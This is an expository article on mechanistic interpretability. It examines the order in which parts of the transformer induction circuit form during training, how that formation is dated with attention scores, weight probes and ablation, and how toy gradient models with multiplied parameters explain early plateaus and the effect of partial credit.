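# The order in which circuit components form during training, and what drives it

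## Circuits, gradients and the induction circuit

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of trained networks, often find that a particular ability depends on a few parts working together, which they call a circuit. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, with parts such as attention heads as its nodes and the flow of information between them as its edges. A component is any part with one job in the circuit, and it can be as small as a single weight matrix inside an attention head.

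The components of a circuit can form at different points in training. Their order and its causes affect whether researchers can predict that an ability is about to appear, and whether checkpoints saved partway through training can show how it arose. Much of the detailed work on this question concerns one small circuit in transformers.

### How a transformer computes

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It converts each token into a vector, called the token's embedding. Each position in the text then has a running vector, called the residual stream, that passes through the layers. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream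 as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any layer it is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have written. Different layers can write into different subspaces, so the same vector can hold both "this token is B" and "the token before it was A". After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities.

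Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, work on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream $x_j$ at each position $j$: a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. To update position $i$, it compares that position's query with the keys at $i$ and at all earlier positions. A softmax over the products $q_i \cdot k_j$, usually after rescaling, gives attention weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one, and the head writes

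$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

into the stream at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that this splits into two separable operations. The query and key matrices settle where the head attends; the value and output matrices settle what it moves from there. One head can therefore hold two components, and they can form at different times.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which for language models is usually $L = -\log P(\text{correct next token})$, averaged over a lot of text. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \partial L / \partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. This rule doesn't refer to circuits. A weight moves only if a small change in it would alter the loss *with every other weight held fixed at its current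 value*, and this condition explains most of what follows.

### The induction circuit on four tokens

Suppose the text so far is "A B C A". B is a reasonable guess for what comes next, because it followed A last time. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B] and note that it holds for any A and B, so a table of common word pairs cannot replace it. The circuit that implements the rule does three jobs.

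The *previous-token head*, in an earlier layer, attends from each position to the one before it, based on position rather than content, and copies that token's identity forward. The position holding B then also carries "preceded by A", the position holding C carries "preceded by B", and the final A carries "preceded by C".

The *induction head*, in a later layer, matches the current token to those marks. At the fourth position, its query is effectively "A". Its keys come from the marks, not the tokens, so it matches position 2, which is marked "preceded by A", and attends to B. A single layer cannot do this because, as Olsson and colleagues explain, a lone head computes its score from only the two positions it compares, and the embedding of B contains no information about what came before it.

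The *output map* turns the attended token into a prediction. It carries the identity of B from position 2 to position 4 in a form that the unembedding matrix converts into a higher score for B. It usually lies in the value and output matrices of the same head that does the matching, so "nearer the output" means later in the computation, not necessarily in a higher layer.

Three groups who studied how this circuit forms divided it into nearly the same parts. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, trained simplified two-layer transformers on synthetic character sequences in which certain characters always had the same successor within a sequence but not across sequences. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, gave two-layer transformers a pair of labelled images and asked for the label of a third. Muşat, Pimentel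 and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, used pairs of random vectors, each pair being an item and its label, and reduced the whole circuit to three numbers.

| Job | Bietti and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Muşat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark each position with its predecessor | first-layer key matrix | subcircuit A: attend to the previous token and copy it forward | $\alpha$ |
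| Match the current token to a mark | second-layer key matrix | subcircuit B: match queries to keys | $\beta$ |
| Turn the attended token into a prediction | second-layer output matrix | subcircuit C: copy the label to the output | $\gamma$ |

The rows do not match exactly. For example, Muşat and colleagues put $\gamma$ in a final linear layer outside the attention head, while Bietti and colleagues train the head's output matrix and leave its value matrix at random values.

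Circuits in language models are also more complicated than a division into three jobs suggests. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) examined a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters and found that its main previous-token head relied on a constant vector written by the first feed-forward layer. Setting that layer's output to zero reduced the head's average attention to the previous token from 0.99 to 0.03. The feed-forward layer is therefore a component too, but none of the three small-model schemes includes it.

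### What the gradient on one component contains

Take a component with weights $w$ that receives an input $x$ and writes an output $u$. The chain rule splits its gradient in two:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} \cdot \frac{\partial u}{\partial w}.$$

The factor $\partial L/\partial u$ measures how much the loss would respond to a change in the component's output. The output affects the loss only through later components, so this factor depends on their current state. The factor $\partial u/\partial w$ depends on $x$, which earlier components supply. For a weight matrix with $u = Wx$, the gradient is the outer product of $\partial L/\partial u$ and $x$, so if either is zero, $W$ does not change.

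A stripped-down circuit for "A B C A" makes this concrete. Let $\alpha$ be the strength with which the first layer writes "preceded by A" at position 2, $\beta$ the strength with which the induction head responds to that mark, and $\gamma$ the strength of the output map. Position 2 then has an attention score of $\alpha\beta$ and the other three positions score zero, so the share of attention on B is

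$$a = \frac{e^{\alpha\beta}}{e^{\alpha\beta} + 3}.$$

The output map adds $\gamma a$ to the score for B and spreads $\gamma(1-a)$ over the tokens at the other three positions. Differentiating $L = -\log P(B)$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta} = -\gamma\,\alpha\; a(1-a)\,G, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = -\gamma\,\beta\; a(1-a)\,G,$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma} = -a\,(1 - P(B)) + (1-a)\,\frac{2P(A) + P(C)}{3},$$

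where $G = 1 - P(B) + \tfrac{1}{3}(2P(A)+P(C))$ is always positive. The gradient on the matching step $\beta$ contains $\gamma$, which stands between it and the loss, and $\alpha$, which supplies its input. The gradient on the previous-token step $\alpha$ contains $\beta$ and $\gamma$, both of them downstream. The output map has nothing trainable after it in this toy, so its gradient contains only the attention it receives and the model's current predictions.

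When all three strengths are zero, the gradients on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vanish, but the gradient on $\gamma$ does not. Attention is spread evenly, so $a = 1/4$, and with a vocabulary of $N$ tokens the gradient on $\gamma$ is $1/N - 1/4$. For the 65 characters that Bietti and colleagues use, that is about −0.23, so gradient descent raises $\gamma$. This happens because an untrained head returns a blend of everything in the context, including B, so predicting the blend works better than guessing among all 65 characters.

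Two simplifications bias this toy model. First, it assumes that an untrained first layer writes nothing useful. Muşat and colleagues note that in their model an untrained first layer still averages over what came before, so some trace of each item reaches its label and gives $\beta$ a weak signal. Second, the toy model assumes that the mark "preceded by A" is useful only in this circuit, but in real text it may well have other uses.

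### The puzzle, and two candidate orders

Singh and colleagues write that presumably neither the previous-token head nor the induction head lowers the loss on its own. They illustrate the difficulty this creates with a model of three vectors in which the loss depends only on their product. The gradient on each vector contains the other two as factors, so all three gradients are small when the vectors are near zero. If a circuit were really like that, it would be unclear what makes any part of it start to form.

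There is good evidence that the parts depend on each other. Fittschen and colleagues copied pieces of a donor model trained on English into an otherwise randomly initialized model, trained the result on 30 million words, and measured how much of the donor's advantage it kept.

| Copied into a random model | Share of the donor's advantage |
|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% |
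| First layer and four induction heads | 39% |
| First layer and all six heads | 79% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| All six heads, without the first layer | 15% |

The induction heads without their previous-token heads did hardly better than random heads. The 64% for previous-token heads is better read as the benefit of a head start than as the benefit of half a circuit, because the model kept training after the transplant and had time to form the missing induction heads.

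One way to resolve the puzzle is partial credit, meaning that a component can lower the loss while the rest of its circuit is still missing. In the toy model, the output map does this to some extent from the start. Such a component can begin to form alone, and as it forms, it strengthens the gradient on its neighbours. The candidate answers differ on where partial credit first arises.

In *output-first order*, components nearest the prediction form before those that feed them. For the induction circuit, this order is the output map, then the match, then the previous-token head. Bietti and colleagues call this "top-down" learning, and others call it "backward". The argument for it, which the toy illustrates, is that no component can receive a useful error signal until the path between it and the loss carries one, and the output map can learn something from unfocused attention.

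In *input-first order*, components nearest the input form before those that read from them: the previous-token head, then the match, then the output map. The argument for this order rests on the other factor in the chain rule. An induction head cannot learn to match marks that the previous-token head has not yet written, and the previous-token head may form without an induction circuit, since the preceding word is useful for predicting text either way. Singh and colleagues found that first-layer heads lowered the loss directly early in training and stopped doing so later. One of Fittschen and colleagues' donor models, trained on an artificial language of brackets, formed a few previous-token heads and no induction heads. Networks are also generally expected to build simple features first and complex ones on top. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) discusses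 that expectation but reports measurements that contradict it, in which the layers nearest the output compressed their representations most. However, compression of a layer is not the same event as the formation of a component, so the result does not settle the order inside a circuit.

One-layer models cannot form the induction circuit, so any component they learn must reduce the loss without it. Elhage and colleagues found both ends of the circuit in such models, in the form of a head that attends to the present or previous token and signs of copying in 10 of 12 heads. The circuit's three components can form in six orders, and output-first and input-first are only the two that follow the path from one end to the other. If both ends can reduce the loss before the circuit is complete, the matching component might form last.

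### Why this circuit, and how far it generalises

The induction circuit is about the smallest circuit that combines operations from different layers, which keeps the mathematics manageable. Bietti and colleagues can write down weights that implement it exactly. Fittschen and colleagues built one by hand inside a random model, and after 30 million words of training the model predicted text as well as the full donor did (a perplexity of 70.5 against 70.9, where lower is better, and 88.4 with no donor). Researchers can also detect the circuit easily by feeding a model a random string of tokens twice and checking whether heads in the second copy attend to the token that followed the same token in the first. The circuit is widespread. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in every model they analysed with more than one layer, up to 13 billion parameters, and the heads appeared at the same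 time as a sudden fall in the loss. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that the function appears early in the training of three more recent models of about a billion parameters.

The induction circuit is not necessarily typical, and the induction rule itself has more than one implementation. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different version in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In that version, the earlier head passes along the *position* of the previous A and the later head steps forward by one, so there is no previous-token head whose formation could be dated. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), the traced induction circuit ran mainly through a feed-forward layer, which the textbook version doesn't use, and another circuit had a different design. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) found that induction heads emerged in a single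 phase of learning, while the circuits for a harder problem, inferring the task itself from examples, emerged in several.

The partial-credit argument applies to even fewer cases. In the toy model, the output map can start forming early because the right answer is already in the context, so a blurred average over the context includes it. A circuit that has to compute its answer, such as one that adds two numbers, may have no such average to start from. Output-first order would then need a different argument.

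## How the formation of a component is dated

To tell output-first order from input-first order, researchers need a date for each component. No component appears at a single step, because its weights change gradually, often over thousands of steps. The usual solution is to pick a measure $m$, evaluate it at every saved checkpoint and take the first checkpoint at which it reaches a threshold $\theta$:

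$$T = \min\{\,t : m(t) \ge \theta\,\}.$$

The date therefore depends on the measure, the threshold and which checkpoints exist. So does the order of the dates.

### What researchers measure

The simplest measures look at where a head attends. Singh and colleagues score their second-layer heads on sequences like "A 0 B 1 A", where 0 and 1 are labels and the right answer is 0:

$$\text{induction strength} = (\text{attention from the last A to } 0) - (\text{attention from the last A to } 1).$$

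The score runs from 0 for a head that ignores the match to 1 for a perfect induction head. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* instead divides a head's attention to the correct position by a uniform baseline. It counts the head as an induction head when this ratio reaches 50, or as a previous-token head when it reaches 100. Scores like these take little compute and work on any model with public checkpoints.

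Weight probes are computed directly from the weight matrices. In the three-number model of Muşat and colleagues, the matching step is simply dated to the first time $\beta$ reaches $\tfrac12$, $T_\beta = \inf\{t : \beta(t) \ge \tfrac12\}$, and likewise for $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. Probing a full weight matrix requires knowing what the finished matrix should contain. Bietti and colleagues know this, so their memory-recall probe can measure the share of tokens for which the matrix gives the correct partner the highest score. This is much harder in a language model, where the target matrix is unknown.

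Some weight measures apply to a pair of components. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that one earlier study tracked the induction circuit with attention scores and a measure of the model's performance, while another used K-composition, which measures how strongly the induction head's key weights read what the previous-token head writes. K-composition dates the connection between the two heads but not the formation of either head.

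Ablation means removing a component from a checkpoint and measuring the damage:

$$\Delta(t) = \text{accuracy}(t) - \text{accuracy}(t)\ \text{without the component}.$$

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* ablates a head by setting its output to zero, and compares the result with the removal of random heads from the same layers, because removing almost anything does some damage. Ablation can find components that attention scores miss. In OLMoE, a language model that uses about a billion of its parameters for each token, one head attends from a token to that token's previous occurrence. Its induction score never rises above the baseline, yet removing it cuts accuracy on an artificial induction test by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. The intact model gets only 4–5% of these sequences right, so the head accounts for most of the accuracy, but the estimate rests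 on few correct answers.

The remaining approach is to supply a component and measure how fast the rest of the circuit learns. Singh and colleagues do this by clamping activations. To supply the whole matching operation, for example, they hold one head's attention at 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else from the start of training, then measure how long the output map takes to learn. They clamp activations because fixing weights was unreliable. When they copied in a trained first layer, the second layer learned much faster if that first layer came from a network with the same random initialization. Different networks store the same information in different subspaces, so a second layer may have to learn which subspace to read from.

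Clamping measures how long a component takes to form when the other components are already in place, so it doesn't date the component's formation in an ordinary run. A component that forms quickly under clamping can still form last in ordinary training, where the others have to form first.

### One training run, two orders

A head's attention depends on its input as well as its weights. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on sequences where each token depends only on the previous one, and plotted both layers' attention at several training steps. They caution that if the first layer differs from its final state, the second layer's attention can look very different from its final pattern, even when the second layer itself is mostly the same as at the end of training.

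An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that both heads of an induction circuit choose among 100 positions, one of which is correct. The previous-token head gives the preceding position a raw score $p$ and every other position zero, so its attention to the preceding position is

$$f = \frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+99}.$$

Let $f$ also be the strength of the mark that this head leaves for the induction head. The induction head's matching weight is $q$, the score it would give to a full-strength mark. The correct position then scores $fq$, the others score zero, and the induction head's attention to the correct position is

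$$s = \frac{e^{fq}}{e^{fq}+99}.$$

Both weights end at 8. The threshold is one half throughout, so a weight counts as formed when it reaches 4, half its final value, and an attention pattern counts as formed when it reaches 0.5.

| Step | Matching weight $q$ | Previous-token weight $p$ | Previous-token attention $f$ | Induction attention $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
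| 2,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | 7 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 7 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 6,000 | 8 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The weight probe and the attention score both date the previous-token head to step 4,000. The weight probe dates the induction head to step 2,000, but the attention score dates it to step 5,000. At step 3,000 the induction head already has three quarters of its final weight, but it attends to the right position only 3% of the time because the signal it reads from the previous-token head is still weak.

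Both measures are valid. The weight probe dates when the head's own parameters are learned, which is what matters for an argument about gradients. The attention score dates when the head starts to work, which matters more for asking when a model gained an ability. But attention scores are biased towards input-first order, because an induction head can't attend correctly until something has written the marks it relies on. A study that uses only attention scores to find that previous-token heads form first therefore hasn't shown that gradient descent learned them first.

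Ablation has a different bias. If every part of a circuit is necessary, removing any one of them has no effect until the whole circuit works, and a large effect afterward. Ablation therefore gives all the parts roughly the same date, regardless of the order in which their weights formed. A component can get an earlier date only if it improves performance before the whole circuit works.

### Thresholds and gaps between checkpoints

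Raising the attention threshold in the example from 0.5 to 0.9 produces a tie, with both heads formed at step 5,000. But if the weights grow steadily between steps 4,000 and 5,000, the induction head reaches 0.9 first, at about step 4,770, and the previous-token head follows at about step 4,900. This happens because the softmax lets the induction head attend very sharply to marks at 88% of full strength when $q$ is large enough. So changing the threshold can reverse the order even when the measure stays the same.

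In real models, a component's formation date also depends on how many heads are required to count it as formed. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* first finds at least three induction heads in OLMo 1B, an open language model, at 23 billion training tokens, and never finds five. Its milestone for previous-token heads is 30 heads at 30 times the baseline, which the model reaches at 117 billion tokens. These dates reveal little about whether induction heads form before the previous-token heads that feed them, because one previous-token head can be enough for a circuit and the milestone requires 30.

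Measuring noise can make a threshold less arbitrary. The same paper scored heads in Pythia 1B, another open model, against randomly chosen target positions. At all five checkpoints it tested, 99% of these meaningless scores fell below about 2.1 times the baseline. A cutoff at the noise level admits 33 to 43 heads from step 5,000 onwards, whereas the 50-times cutoff admits only a handful. Measuring noise can show that a threshold is too low, but it can't determine how strong a head must be to count as formed.

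Checkpoint spacing also limits precision. The strongest induction head in the finished Pythia model scores 3.9 times the baseline at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 times at 6.3 billion, the next checkpoint in the main series. The paper dates the head's formation to 6.3 billion tokens, but it could have crossed the threshold anywhere between the two checkpoints. The noise test includes a checkpoint at about 2.1 billion tokens, where the model's best-scoring head already scores 125 times the baseline. At least one induction head had therefore formed by about a third of the recorded token count.

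The paper also tracks a participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a head's output varies. For the same Pythia head, this ratio has risen tenfold by 0.54 billion tokens, when the induction score is still zero. The paper reports that the induction score rises after about 12 times as many tokens as the ratio does, but given the gaps in the data on both sides, the factor could be anywhere from 2 to 47. The ratio is a general sign of specialisation, so its early rise doesn't mean that the head had begun to do induction.

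Public checkpoints can't show which of two components formed first if both had formed by the earliest one. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already passes the paper's milestones for both induction heads and previous-token heads, so either could have formed first.

### Starting to form and settling

A single date also doesn't show how long formation takes. Barez and colleagues report that induction heads in the models studied by Olsson and colleagues formed over a window from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The date falls at the start of such a window if the threshold is low and near the end if it is high. Dating when a component settles requires a different rule, such as taking the first checkpoint after which the measure stays within 10% of its final value.

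The first component to start forming may not be the first to settle. When Bietti and colleagues trained all the layers together, their probe of the output matrix improved quickly at the start, long before the model was good at using its context. Later in training, the same probe got slightly worse as tension developed between the output matrix and the feed-forward layer. They suggest that the feed-forward layer had begun to use the induction head's output, so the matrix they were testing for may no longer have been the right target.

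The date assigned to a whole circuit can depend heavily on whether most or all of its heads must have formed. In OLMo 1B, two of the three final induction heads pass the screening threshold at 10 billion tokens, but all three pass only at the last checkpoint, after about 3 trillion. The third head ends at 56 times the baseline, barely above the threshold, so a slightly higher threshold would exclude it. Heads can also lose the role after acquiring it, and a search that works backwards from the finished model will miss those heads.

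### Duplicate heads

Ablation can miss a component that has formed. In the model that Singh and colleagues trained, all eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some extent. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect, so a test that required a large drop in accuracy would detect none of them.

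The reverse test switched off every second-layer head except one. The strongest head alone got about 98% of the answers right, and so did the other seven together. Removing one head measures only what the others can't make up for, so it isn't a reasonable way to date a component that has duplicates. Keeping only one head is reasonable because it measures what that head can do.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, used this idea on a two-layer language model with two induction heads. At every checkpoint, they removed each head in turn and tracked how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a common measure of how well it uses context. The improvement came at different times depending on which head they removed, because one head formed several thousand steps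 before the other.

The paper cross-checks the ablation dates with the local learning coefficient, which estimates how much the loss rises when a head's weights are randomly disturbed. The coefficient's peaks for the two heads, measured on computer code, matched the dates from ablation. The paper acknowledges that the estimator assumes a model is at a minimum of the loss, which is probably not true in the middle of training. The agreement makes the staggered dates more convincing, but the coefficient alone would be weak evidence for them.

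### When two curves rise together

Even if the dates are sound, component A forming just before component B doesn't show that A enabled B. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) makes a related inference about components and abilities. In Pythia models of several sizes, the heads that copy a person's name into the answer of a small grammatical task emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training, during or just before the models learned the task. These heads also contribute most to the finished circuit, so the paper concludes that they are responsible for the ability. That is a reasonable claim about what performs the task, but it doesn't establish what allowed the heads to form. An earlier component or a change in the loss, for example, could have triggered both the heads and the improvement.

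When a model improves as a component forms, the matching curves don't show that the component caused all of the improvement. In experiments by Fittschen and colleagues, a model with parts from an English-trained donor gained an advantage over an ordinary model as it formed induction heads. The advantage peaked at about 30% while only that model had them and narrowed as the ordinary model formed its own. But a model with parts from a bracket-language donor also gained an advantage, which peaked at about 15% after 4 to 5 million words, before either it or the ordinary model had any induction heads. Other inherited structure must have been helping there, and it may have contributed in the English case too.

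Ablating components at each checkpoint doesn't remove this problem. It tests causally what the model uses at step $t$, but not whether A's formation affected how B was learned. For this reason, Singh and colleagues classify measurements from an ordinary training run as correlational, even when each point on the curve comes from an ablation. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that removing an induction head from the finished model shows only that the ability depends on the head at that checkpoint.

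To show that component A enabled component B, an experiment has to change when A becomes available. If supplying A early makes B form earlier, and holding A back delays B, then A's formation affects B's, whatever their two curves look like in an ordinary run. Olsson and colleagues made one such change by building the previous-token head's contribution into the attention calculation, which allowed the circuit to form within a single layer.

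## Why components that depend on each other learn slowly at first

Supplying one component of a circuit can make the others form many times faster. A model with only three numbers shows how large this effect can be. It also shows that components can depend on each other completely without that dependence determining which forms first.

### Three numbers that multiply

The three-vector model that Singh and colleagues use becomes simpler still if each vector shrinks to a single number. Call the numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, one for each component, and let the circuit work perfectly when their product is 1:

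$$L = \tfrac12\,(1 - abc)^2.$$

The derivative with respect to $a$ is $-(1-abc)\,bc$, so in the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1 - abc)\,bc,$$

and $b$ and $c$ follow matching equations. One unit of time is $1/\eta$ training steps, or 100 steps at a step size of 0.01. The factor $1-abc$ is the remaining error. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the error is as large as it will ever be, but $bc$ is only 0.01, so $a$ hardly moves.

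Three numbers that start equal stay equal. Each follows $dx/dt = x^2(1-x^3)$, so the time needed to get from $x_0$ to $x_1$ is

$$t = \int_{x_0}^{x_1} \frac{dx}{x^2(1-x^3)} = \frac{1}{x_0} - \frac{1}{x_1} + \int_{x_0}^{x_1}\frac{x\,dx}{1-x^3}.$$

The last integral adds only about 0.13 to the time needed to reach 0.5, so that time depends almost entirely on the starting value. It is about 8 units (10 − 2 + 0.13) when starting from 0.1 and about 98 when starting from 0.01.

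| Time | Each number | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.492 |
| 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.383 |
| 8.9 | 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.216 |
| 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.037 |

The loss falls by less than 2% in the first five time units and by about 90% in the last 1.4. All three numbers rise throughout, and each rise strengthens the gradient on the other two, so the plateau ends without any special event. A sudden fall in the loss is therefore not evidence that any component formed suddenly.

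The wait depends heavily on how many of the numbers gradient descent has to learn. The next table gives the time to reach 0.5 when the other numbers are fixed at 1.

| Numbers to learn | Starting from 0.1 | Starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One ($b = c = 1$) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Two ($c = 1$) | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Three | 8.1 | 98 |

With one number to learn, the starting value $x_0$ barely affects how long learning takes. With two, the length of the initial plateau grows with the logarithm of $1/x_0$, and with three it grows with $1/x_0$ itself. Singh and colleagues find the same contrast with vectors, where only a vector that learns alone avoids the plateau. Their clamping experiments build on this result.

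### How well the product describes a real network

Products of more numbers take longer to learn. Four numbers starting at 0.1 take about 48 time units to reach 0.5, and five take about 331. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) studies this kind of loss, which depends on the product of $k$ numbers, and finds that training time can grow exponentially with $k$.

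A long chain of components learns slowly when many of them start near zero, but length alone does not make it slow. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) analysed networks without nonlinearities and found that even an infinitely deep one need take only a finite number of extra steps to learn. Unlike the comparison above, theirs fixes the starting value of the whole product, at 0.001 in their experiments on handwritten digits. Each factor in their deepest network, which has 99 weight matrices, therefore starts at about 0.93.

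How slowly a component learns at first depends on how much of it already points in the useful direction. This amount can start near zero even though the weights in a real network usually don't. A random vector in 1,000 dimensions, for example, typically has only about 3% of its length along any given direction.

Products of this kind also appear in the equations for transformers. Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, analysed a one-layer transformer that sorts sequences into two classes, with all its weights starting at a small scale $\varepsilon$. When they expanded the loss in powers of $\varepsilon$, the first term that depended on the weights was a product of three matrices: the value matrix and the two matrices of the feed-forward layer. They write $E$ for the strength of this product and show that, when it is positive, it grows at least as fast as

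$$\frac{dE}{dt} = 3E^{4/3}.$$

The product $u = abc$ of three equal numbers obeys $du/dt = 3u^{4/3}(1-u)$, which is the same law while the remaining error, $1-u$, is still close to 1.

Training can also get stuck when the three weights are single numbers, which almost never happens when they are random matrices. If $a$ starts at −0.1 and the other two at 0.1, all three shrink towards zero and stay there. Chen and Luo prove that with random Gaussian initial weights, the solutions to their simplified equations leave the region around zero with probability 1.

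### The differences between the squares

The product model has a property that bears directly on order. Multiplying the equation for $a$ by $2a$ gives

$$\frac{d(a^2)}{dt} = 2abc\,(1 - abc).$$

The right-hand side is the same for all three numbers, so $a^2$, $b^2$ and $c^2$ change at the same rate. The differences $a^2 - b^2$, $b^2 - c^2$ and $a^2 - c^2$ therefore stay constant throughout training. Saxe and colleagues trace these conserved quantities to a symmetry of the loss, which depends only on the product and so doesn't change when $a$ is doubled and $b$ is halved.

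This means that whichever positive number starts larger stays larger and reaches any threshold first. But the lead soon becomes trivial. Suppose $a$ starts at 0.2 and the other two at 0.1. The difference $a^2 - b^2$ stays at 0.03, so when $a$ reaches 0.5, the others are at 0.47. $a$ takes about 5.6 time units to reach 0.5, and the others reach it about 0.14 units later. At the end of training, $a$ is 1.01 and the others are 0.995. Widely spaced checkpoints would miss such a small gap, and a different random start could reverse the order.

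The product thus explains the delay but not the direction. Relabelling the previous-token head as the output map would change nothing in the equations.

Similar quantities exist in transformers. Chen and Luo derive them for their three matrices. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) fully describes the conserved quantities of a single attention layer. It also shows that adding a skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output, does not change the block's conservation laws.

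The conservation is exact only under gradient flow. In the three-number model, a finite gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by $1 - \eta^2(1-abc)^2c^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $c$ no larger than 1, each step shrinks this difference by at most 1%, which reduces the head start further. Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, departs from gradient flow much more. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so a tiny gradient doesn't always produce a tiny step. Predictions that depend on tiny gradients should therefore hold less well under Adam.

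### Partial credit gives the order a direction

Components form in a consistent order only if something breaks the symmetry between them. Differences in starting size or learning rate can do this, but whoever trains the network chooses those. The main asymmetry that comes from the task itself is partial credit, which means that one component can reduce the loss somewhat before the others have formed.

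Adding one term to the model shows the effect. Suppose $c$ is also useful without the other two:

$$L = \tfrac12(1-abc)^2 + \tfrac12(1-c)^2, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = (1-abc)\,ab + (1-c).$$

With all three numbers at 0.1, the new term increases $c$ at a rate of 0.9, compared with 0.01 from the old term. $c$ reaches 0.5 after about 0.6 time units, and the other two numbers reach it after about 2.5, compared with 8.1 without the new term. Partial credit for one component therefore also speeds up the components that receive none, because it leaves fewer small factors in the product.

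Moving the extra term from $c$ to $a$ would make $a$ come first, so partial credit can produce either output-first or input-first order. The example is a favorable case because the extra term pulls $c$ towards exactly the value the circuit needs. In other cases, a component's early use could pull it towards a value that training would later have to correct.

In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) tested the idea by removing the partial credit a model gets for learning one component before the other. They used translation models with an older recurrent design, in which a single attention mechanism chooses which input word to use for each output word. Such a model has to learn both how to translate each word and which input word to attend to. It can start learning translations while its attention is still uniform, because an input word and its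 translation repeatedly appear in the same sentence pairs. Learning where to attend is harder to start, because attending to the right word doesn't help until the model can translate it.

To check the first half of this claim, they trained models with attention frozen at uniform and ranked the input words by how strongly those models associated them with the correct output. On three translation datasets, the word that a normally trained model attended to most ranked in the top 5% in 29–36% of cases, compared with 6–7% by chance. Much of what attention later picks out can therefore be learned before attention works, although the match is far from complete.

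Snell and colleagues tested a task with no early signal, in which models had to copy inputs that were all reorderings of the same 40 words. Uniform attention averages over the whole input, so it produces the same result for every example and gives no clue about which input word goes with which output word. Across 20 random seeds, some models failed to learn to copy. When each input instead contained 40 words from a pool of 60, every model succeeded.

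This is good evidence because the architecture could express the solution in both cases, and only the statistics of the data changed. Some models still learned from the reorderings, so partial credit helps a great deal but isn't necessary. In other tasks, no component gets partial credit, so only the starting values and the noise of training determine the order in which components form.

### Value weights before queries and keys

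The same asymmetry exists inside a single attention head. The gradient on the key matrix has the query matrix as a factor, and vice versa, so if both start near zero, both change slowly at first. The value matrix doesn't have this problem, because its gradient has the attention weights as a factor, and these sum to 1 from the start.

Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, observed this consequence in a one-layer transformer trained to fill in missing words in artificial documents. Each document drew its words from a few of ten topics, and each topic had ten words. All the weight matrices started near zero and trained together. For the first 400 steps, the value matrix grew while the query and key matrices stayed close to zero. From step 400 to step 1,000, the query and key matrices grew and the size of the value matrix levelled off.

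Even with uniform attention, the model can reduce its loss by learning that each visible word makes other words on the same topic more likely. This is most of the task, since training the value matrix with attention frozen at uniform gave a loss only slightly higher than training everything. The order of learning is therefore clear in this case, but learned attention, the later component, adds little.

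Li and colleagues found roughly the same two stages in a four-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia. The value matrices grew in the first 100 steps, and the query and key matrices grew from about step 100 to step 400. They dated the stages by the size of the matrices, not by what the heads do. They also report that the two stages are not usually visible with common default settings, and that the effect is sensitive to the initialization and the learning rate. This may be because, as in the three-number model, queries and keys that start at a moderate size give each other a usable gradient from the beginning, which shortens the delay until the stages overlap.

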